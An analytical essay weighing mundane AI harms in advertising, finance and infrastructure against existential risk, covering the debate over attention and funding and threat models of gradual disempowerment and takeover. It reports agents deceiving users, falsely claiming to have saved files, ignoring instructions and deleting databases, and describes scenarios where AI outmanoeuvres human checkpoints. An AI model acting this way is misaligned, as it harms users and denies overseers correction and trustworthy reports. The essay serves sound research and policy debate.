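The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, looks for cases that the news misses. It searches public posts on X for signs that an AI system deceived its user or ignored instructions. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, including more than 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The OECD monitor has a single entry for the news of the July figure, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so one incident in the OECD's count can represent more than 300 in the observatory's.

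Between October 2025 and March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm and that included an image or a link to a chat. A language model narrowed these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

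Nearly three-quarters of the 698 had a score of exactly 5, the lowest that counts, so a slightly stricter threshold would have left only 182. In a check on 52 posts, Claude agreed with two human reviewers' joint scores at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This supports the scoring, but a screenshot can still be fake or leave out the user's instructions.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over that period. Public attention doesn't obviously explain the rise, because the number of posts that passed the first filter increased only 1.7 times. But people were also using more AI agents. If users gave agents one million tasks in the first month and five million in the last, there would have been 65 incidents per million tasks at the start and 64 at the end. Those task numbers are invented, because posts on X don't show how many tasks agents were given. If the method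 stayed the same, July's "record surge" of just over 300 incidents was about the same as the count for the month to 12 March.

An incident can also be as minor as an agent falsely claiming to have saved a file, or as serious as one deleting a company's database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse, and that simple errors might explain many of the serious ones. The serious harms include the AWS outage involving Kiro, which Amazon blames on Kiro's user. But the researchers expect that many incidents never appear on X, partly because companies don't let employees share such material. The count is useful for finding new kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how likely an AI system is to harm a user.

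### Comparing the three industries

A good estimate of the harm AI adds needs a comparison group, such as the German petrol stations that had no local competitor. A platform could create one for scams by turning off personalised ad delivery for a random group of users and comparing their scam losses with everyone else's. Outsiders can't run this experiment, and Meta's leaked estimates cover its revenue from scam ads, not victims' losses.

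In finance, much of the concern is about losses that haven't happened, and past losses can't test warnings about them. For example, according to Dagens PS (2026), Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has warned that heavy borrowing and optimism about AI could worsen a future market fall.

Infrastructure failures are usually the best explained, because engineers can reconstruct them from records. Most of the large ones involved ordinary software rather than AI. Net harm is harder to calculate, because stoppages of self-driving cars, such as Waymo's, must be weighed against any crashes the cars prevent.

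| Industry | Best documented harm | Strength of the causal evidence | Largest gap in measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Over $2 billion in reported US losses in 2025 to scams that began on social media | Moderate that weak enforcement lets more scam ads run; weak on how much automated ranking adds to losses | What people lose to paid scam ads, with and without automated ranking |
| Finance, including pricing | Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million; 28% higher margins where two rival petrol stations both adopted pricing software | Strong for Knight's faulty code; fairly strong for pricing software; very weak for AI that learns to trade | How many firms rely on similar models, and how those models behave in live markets |
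| Infrastructure | CrowdStrike's update, which crashed 8.5 million computers | Strong for ordinary software; limited to a few cases for AI | How often AI agents and people each cause failures, and what those failures cost everyone else |

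## Do mundane harms deserve more attention than dramatic ones?

Losses from scam ads and overpriced petrol are hard to estimate, but an AI takeover has never happened, so there are no losses from one to measure. Some critics conclude that researchers, journalists and lawmakers should concentrate on the harms people already suffer. Their opponents reply that a possible disaster on that scale needs attention long before it happens. Much of the argument is about *existential risk*, which in this debate usually means the risk that AI leads to human extinction.

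### The case for putting present harms first

The simplest argument for giving mundane harms more attention is that they are already happening. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe harm to workers, such as wage theft through the software that manages them. Courts and regulators can identify the people harmed and help them.

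Whether known victims should come first depends partly on values. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who work on present harms tend to prioritise people who already carry more than their share of society's burdens, while those who work on existential risk mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, adds an argument from rights. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), favours moral views on which benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On such a view, a slightly lower risk of extinction for everybody doesn't make up for jailing an innocent man because a face-recognition program misidentified him.

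The evidence for present harms is also better. Loi and colleagues point out that the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, while the probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from asking experts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly object that estimates of AI risk lack the kind of records insurers use to set prices, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of the same name. But the size of a harm may be very uncertain even when there is good evidence that it exists. The Consumer Federation's estimate of American losses to online crime could be $80 billion or $800 billion, depending on which survey of victims it used.

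People can also test remedies for present harms in a way that they can't test measures against an AI takeover. When a special team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content, Meta's own figures showed the drop, as well as the rebound after Meta disbanded the team.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, partly because it doesn't require a correct forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they suggest paying experts to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. This screening would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they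 should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking of the risks depends on a forecast, though. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. If so, they argue, entrenched bias, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They describe this future as the median outcome and admit they can't be certain of it. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a very different future could accept the whole argument and still worry about an AI takeover.

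### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Hanna and Bender think that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from products already on sale. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement that compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. That summer, executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks", which Hanna and Bender call toothless.

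Loi and colleagues explain why a company might prefer to warn about the distant risk of losing control of AI. If AI stays under control, the warning has cost the company nothing, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter, whereas a rule against discrimination would cost the company money this year.

A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Companies also have an interest in people believing that AI is safe. The reply *AI is not normal technology* (2026) similarly suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Each side can explain why the other's view is convenient, but that doesn't show which view is right.

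Hanna and Bender also rely on the technical claim that language models can't reason and that all-powerful machines going rogue are a fantasy. This was easier to defend in early 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although that incident fell far short of a takeover. AlgorithmWatch doesn't rely on such a claim. It accepts that future people matter and takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to letting guessed probabilities override everything else.

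### Harms that leave no incident to report

Some mundane harms are happening now but are easy to overlook. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on a long history of use. They think this happens when safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes, single answers or identifiable incidents.

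One example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong with it. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it harder to consider any other.

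Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm attracts less notice. First, it has no dramatic moment. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of independent judgement may leave no clear record. Second, the cause is uncertain, since growing isolation may lead a user to talk to the chatbot rather than result from it. Third, researchers have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a small group that does badly.

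Li and colleagues argue that mundane harms deserve equally serious attention to dramatic ones, but they say they don't rank all these harms above existential threats or assume the harms are as severe. They present the chatbot example as an illustration and cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced people's loneliness. They rely mostly on research into social media, which they treat as a guide to what to look for in chatbots, not as proof that the same thing will happen.

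Trajectory neglect therefore fits poorly with the argument from better evidence. If present harms should come first because people can document them, a slow decline in people's judgement has a rather weak claim to priority. Li and colleagues would reply that difficulty in measuring a harm isn't evidence that it's absent. That's true, but people who worry about takeover can make the same argument.

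Vivid catastrophes also may not hold the public's attention best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A lost job is vivid too, so this doesn't refute Li and colleagues. But it suggests that people respond more to harms they can picture in their own lives, which is hard to do with either extinction or the gradual loss of judgement.

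Harm can also escape notice when it is spread across many people. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) expects companies to prevent most single failures that would cost billions, but finds it entirely plausible that AI mistakes could cost a few hundred million people a total of a billion dollars. Each person would lose only a few dollars, which hardly anyone would go to court over.

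### The case for taking a small chance seriously

One argument for paying more attention to dramatic harms is their severity. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

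Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how low the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity might be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit. The comparison doesn't specify the AI equivalent of one flight. If the limit applied to each year, a one in 10 million chance of losing eight billion people would still mean an average of 800 deaths a year.

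Price argues that the burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to set the risk aside, and that being very confident isn't enough when the stakes are this high. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that AI could never take over, but thinks that if it could, the chance of a disastrous takeover would be 10%. The critic's overall estimate is then 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the aviation figure.

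People in charge can also be confident and wrong. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Engineers at the booster rocket supplier argued for hours against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them. Price concedes that these engineers had designed the parts in question, so it was much clearer whose opinion should count than it is with AI.

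Price's rule faces an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might destroy the world. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts to filter out such claims, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5% chance of outcomes such as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence.

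AlgorithmWatch's objection applies here because this figure is a collection of opinions. Experts also disagree about which error is more common. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another that people expect it to come from rogue AI instead of slow structural harm to society. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Distrusting the 5% estimate doesn't justify assuming the probability is low, since a figure like 0.0001% has no better source.

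### One chance, and many future people

People usually learn from disasters. US exchanges tightened their circuit breakers after the flash crash, and Waymo changed its software after the San Francisco blackout. Nobody could make such changes after human extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write that if AI far more capable than people does pose such a risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

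Some sceptics expect plenty of warning because an advanced AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until machines ran the whole economy. That would let people reconsider at each step. Swoboda and colleagues agree that choices made before anyone builds such a system could prevent disaster. But they doubt that later checks would work, because a system that outperformed people at planning and persuasion might get past the checkpoints. Many sceptics doubt that AI will have the extraordinary abilities this argument assumes, but someone who expects them would have reason not to wait for a clear warning.

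Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, or even dominate them. Loi and colleagues object that, on this view, even a 1% chance of losing a practically endless future outweighs any harm that affects only the present. Respecting the rights of people alive now can then look unimportant.

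This is a fair objection to using one enormous number to settle every question, but the case for concern doesn't depend on future generations. A 0.1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of eight million lives, which most people would consider worth preventing. The argument relies more on future people when the chance is extremely small.

This creates pressure to act before the evidence is complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says that AI's abilities are changing quickly and that policymakers will have to decide under uncertainty. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay sets out the contrary view that new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. The essay compares the current situation to the start of the Industrial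 Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

Acting early also harms people. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting which models companies may release would burden many innocent people to stop a few who might do wrong. They point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible. Because openly available models are only months behind the best ones, they think a government relying on such restrictions would have to keep tightening them.

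They concede that AI poses real risks of misuse and that the transition won't be smooth by default. In Narayanan's conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, the summary on catastrophic risks reads "We have work to do but we're on track." Price's rule identifies when a risk is too serious to dismiss. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't by itself justify the restrictions they oppose, because a government still has to ask whether a particular ban would lower the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

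### Total size and the next dollar

An invented example shows how a risk can be the larger one without being the best place to spend more money. Suppose mundane harms cost a country 10 units a year with certainty, while a disaster would cost 100,000 units if it happened. The expected loss from the disaster is its yearly chance multiplied by 100,000. The two are equal when:

chance × 100,000 = 10, so chance = 0.01%

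If the disaster has more than a 0.01% chance of happening each year, its expected loss is larger than that of the mundane harms. At 0.1%, its expected loss is 100 units a year, ten times that of the mundane harms.

Now suppose the government can spend a fixed budget on either problem. Spending it on fraud checks and safer software would cut the mundane harms by 20% and save 2 units a year. Spending it on preventing the disaster would cut the chance by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, and save an average of 1 unit. The government would do more good by spending this budget on the mundane harms, even though they are the smaller problem.

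| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss per year | Saved by cutting that chance by a hundredth | Saved by cutting mundane harms by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

The best use of the government's next dollar depends on how much loss that dollar can prevent, rather than on the total that could be lost. Spending on a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce may be a poor use of money, although research into how to reduce it could be an excellent one.

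The answer can also change as the government spends. After the first budget, mundane harms total 8 units. With the easiest fixes done, a second budget of the same size might cut that by only 10%, or 0.8 units. Preventing the disaster would then be better, because it would avert 1 unit. The best plan here is to spend some on each problem, so asking which one deserves the money may be the wrong question.

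A government can measure the example's 20% fall in fraud, at least roughly, but no study could detect a fall in the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.099%. A funder who pays only for measurable results would therefore choose to reduce the mundane harms in every row of the table, even the last, where reducing the chance of disaster would save five times as much.

People wouldn't quickly learn from experience that they had made the mistake, either. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 95% chance that 50 years will pass without it. People looking back would then see 500 units of mundane harm and no disaster, and might well decide that prevention had been a waste.

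The best choice changes so much between the top and bottom rows that it would be valuable to find out which row the world is in. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal, and Price wants them to investigate risks that others dismiss. They disagree about much else, but both positions support funding research on how likely a disaster is.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

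The claim that dramatic warnings draw attention away from present harms is easier to test, at least among the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The experiment had four groups. Three each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact of those outcomes would be.

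The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
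| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that a result this large would be unusual if the headlines had no effect. Researchers commonly use 0.05 as the cut-off. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they tested many hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance.

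Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed significance. It is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments, but it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Based on the third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible.

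People in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. This was true even of those who had just read about extinction.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the research as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems.

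That caution is sensible, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Months of news coverage could have a different effect. Rating both kinds of risk also doesn't require choosing between them. A person can give fraud and extinction eight out of ten each, but a minister with an hour for a meeting has to decide how to divide it between them.

### Does the discussion crowd out regulation?

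Swoboda and colleagues examined the wider claim about companies and politicians by dividing it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering public discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

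Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the debate about extinction, but they have been prominent in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

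They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but acknowledge that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time cleaning the training data, which some researchers would expect to do nothing to reduce existential risk.

The analysis by Swoboda and colleagues is a useful correction to a claim that people often repeat without evidence, but it doesn't measure how much talk of extinction has affected attention to present harms. They cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for groups that work on it, but both might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. A few laws from one state can show that politicians are able to deal with present harms, but not how many more they would have passed otherwise. One of the paper's seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute,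 which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That isn't a reason to reject the analysis, just as a company's interest isn't a reason to reject a warning.

Hoes and Gilardi asked members of the public for their opinions, so their experiments can't show what happens to funding, expertise or lawmakers' time. Those resources are limited, so they are where people are most likely to have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

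Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Whether this took money from work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded, which might have been audits of hiring software or malaria nets. Bristow and colleagues add that the two camps don't agree that there is an imbalance.

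Work on present harms often competes with things other than research on existential risk, such as company revenue. Meta reportedly limited how much revenue its advertiser-vetting team could cost the company. That limit protected advertising income, and it could have existed even if nobody had heard of existential risk.

Expertise is harder than money to share between research on present harms and research on alignment. Bristow and colleagues trace the first to work on fairness and the social study of technology, and the second to the theory of controlling machines. Critics complain that the alignment field has been better at recruiting university students. A student who learns to test models for deception may be of little help in a case about rents. But some skills are useful in both fields. Someone who can trace why an AI agent entered a stranger's network can probably also trace why one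 deleted a customer's database.

The evidence on lawmaking mostly shows access to legislators. Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship, paid for by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Such access is a reasonable concern in a democracy, but it doesn't show that the Senate dropped a bill on discrimination or fraud as a result. A better test would track how committees divided their hearings, staff and draft laws before and after warnings of extinction became common, and compare legislatures that heard many such warnings with those that heard few.

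Competition for a legislature's time matters less when one law helps with both kinds of harm. According to Bristow and colleagues, people focused on mundane harms and people focused on dramatic ones already support many of the same proposals, and both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability. Carlini places present harms and extinction on a single spectrum of increasingly capable AI, and wants the two groups to work together to persuade everyone else that things might go wrong. The groups would still disagree about measures such as restricting openly available models, which might delay a dangerous system but would also take useful tools away from people who defend hospitals and water systems.

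## Could many ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that scams, market shocks and outages could together bring down a civilisation. If she is right, people who work on these mundane harms are already working on existential risk. Her definition of existential risk includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

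Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In what she calls *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society until a further shock causes a collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

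### The step the argument needs

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the harms making one another worse and reducing society's ability to correct them. Many harms would not add up to a catastrophe if society repaired the damage as fast as it occurred, because the total would stay level however long this continued.

Suppose a country suffers *h* points of new damage a year and repairs half of all outstanding damage. The damage levels off at 2*h*. Now suppose each point of outstanding damage also lowers the repair rate by one percentage point, because officials and engineers are overworked or people no longer trust them. Outstanding damage D then stays level only when:

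h = (0.5 − 0.01 × D) × D

| New damage per year | Outstanding damage, repair rate fixed at 50% | Outstanding damage, repair rate falls | Extra shock that starts a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | More than 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 20 | More than 10 |
| 7 | 14 | Keeps growing | None needed |

At 6 points a year, the country is still stable, but a shock it would have survived at 4 points can start a decline that never stops. Above 6.25 points, it declines even without a shock.

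These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that damage slows repair. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how strong that effect is. She leaves the critical thresholds to later work and says researchers still have to build models of the feedback and test them against historical data.

Her main illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story shows how separate harms might combine, but the attack alone would be a disaster even in a healthy society. A better test of her idea would be a small shock that did enormous damage only because of the earlier harms.

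### What drives the other accounts

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks machine learning could cause a slow catastrophe by making people better at getting what they can measure, which may be only a proxy for what they want.

Christiano thinks developers could probably train AI systems to avoid obvious violence, perhaps by rewarding actions whose results look acceptable on video. But the videos might still look fine after society had gone badly off course, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. His account starts with ordinary proxies, but it also includes AI systems that seek influence and eventually come into conflict with people. In the comments on the post, he agreed that a robot takeover would follow the slow part of his story, perhaps within about a year.

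Andrew Critch's 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes scenarios in which humanity dies out mainly through competition, without any single person or machine causing it. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", as quoted in a notice for Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. His obvious examples are wars and economies. If one manager refuses to automate a steelworks, a competitor who does automate takes the customers, and the industry becomes automated anyway.

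*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a paper by Critch and Stuart Russell that describes where this could lead. In their scenario, automated companies prefer to trade with one another because people slow them down. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers, so it has no commercial reason to keep them safe.

But companies also have owners, and a fully automated company could be just as efficient as its rivals while spending its profits on keeping its owners alive and well. Critch's story therefore needs a further assumption, such as that AI managers stop serving the owners, or that companies cause pollution that every owner dislikes but none can stop alone.

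Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI did most of the work people do now, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. The paper's closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens. The precedent is suggestive, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy.

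In the milder version of the scenario, people get richer and crime falls, but people lose influence. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs. The milder version involves few of the harms recorded in fraud reports or incident databases, so a fall in scams or outages would be weak evidence of whether it was happening.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, stays closest to the ordinary harms. The paper, by a philosopher at Oxford, assumes at the outset that many people and institutions share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has insatiable goals. A *polycrisis* is a set of harms that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales gives four reasons to expect one from AI:

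- unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments;
- constant emergencies could use up the staff and money needed for the next one;
- rich people could buy protection and lose interest in fixing the problem;
- disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

A society in this state might let a few people take extreme power, or hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests. Accumulative risk can also increase decisive risk, because such a society would be worse at stopping a takeover. AI systems that already ran much of society would need less ability to seize the rest.

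These writers disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that in his median outcome, people avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study further, as NASA studies ways a mission might fail without predicting that it will.

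### AI that makes other dangers worse

AI might also contribute to a catastrophe that has another immediate cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the idea of a *risk factor* from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.

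Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that current AI can play this role. A race between the United States and China to lead in AI could discourage cooperation on other dangers and raise the chance of war. Large technology companies can also resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

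Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%, and rivalry over AI raises it to 11%. AI would then be a risk factor for nuclear war, even though no AI system had attacked anyone. But this rivalry might replace some other rivalry, and AI might help governments detect a false alarm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could also reduce existential risks, but they set those benefits aside and don't estimate the net effect. Their paper supports the claim that AI can raise these risks through known mechanisms, but not that it raises them overall.

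### One chain across three industries

None of these accounts traces the steps from a particular scam ad to a particular disaster. The chain below is an attempt to do so, using events from advertising, finance and infrastructure.

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads cost people money | Observed | Victims' complaints and Meta's own documents |
| People stop believing genuine messages from banks and officials | Plausible | Bales expects disinformation to have this effect, but the evidence on scam ads doesn't measure it |
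| A false report makes share prices fall, and trading programs deepen the fall | Each half observed separately | The 2013 White House hoax and the 2010 flash crash |
| Investors don't believe the denials, so prices stay low | Plausible | In 2013 prices recovered as denials spread |
| A long slump leaves a cloud company short of engineers and spare equipment | Speculative | Neither the hoax nor the flash crash lasted long enough to test this |
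| A fault at the company disables many other services | Observed | The AWS outage of October 2025 |
| Shortages and distrust turn the outage into a permanent collapse | Speculative | None of the outages in this history came close |

In slides for a seminar in Norway, Woods (2025) mentions the AWS outage and others at Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare, all within about a month.

The evidence for harm within each industry is much better than the evidence for links between industries. Scams, sudden market falls and cloud outages all happen, but the links between these events are plausible or speculative. In each observed case, recovery began within minutes or hours, although some victims never got their money back.

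If each of the four plausible or speculative links had a 20% chance of following from the one before, and the other links were certain, the whole chain would occur on average once in 625 attempts, which is a good reason to distrust any one detailed story. But a society could face many such chains. If 100 independent chains began, the chance of at least one reaching the end would be about 15%. Real chains share links, though, so they can fail together. For example, if denials reliably calm markets, every chain that depends on people disbelieving a denial will fail.

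### Would people repair the damage?

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were far less connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic supports her claim that damage can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that societies can't recover. The same connections also helped vaccines and money reach people who needed them.

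A different reply is that people may lose the ability to repair the harm before they decide to do so. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. This is a reason to worry about very extensive delegation, but not about an ad auction, which its owner can still switch off.

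Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that a slow decline would last. In the 2019 discussion, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control. On this view, the world would move fairly quickly towards either repair or takeover.

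Others expect people to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including only feedback that makes things worse and treating the public as onlookers. He points to English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to screenwriters who went on strike for protection against AI. The criticism goes a little too far, because Kasirzadeh's model allows temporary recoveries and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments in her example respond with even more of it.

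Kulveit and colleagues answer that police and armies equipped with AI might predict protests and stop them early. They also warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies to support all the people who have lost their jobs, they keep an income but depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. That is a real risk, but voters who received the payments would have a strong reason to defend them, as pensioners do now.

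Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict, which he calls a *social singularity*. A society that resisted might avoid quietly losing influence but have a violent struggle instead.

### Would the harms stay separate?

Many harms happen in the same year without affecting one another. A fake coat shop in Ohio doesn't make a taxi stop in Wuhan. Bales acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, because a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves such cases out because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong. That makes sense for a study of possible failures, but the paper can't show whether interactions usually increase harm more than they reduce it.

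Shared technology makes failures more likely to coincide. For example, funds that use the same model may all sell on the same day. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that people may not notice a shared failure, because AI agents that make the same mistake appear to confirm one another's answers.

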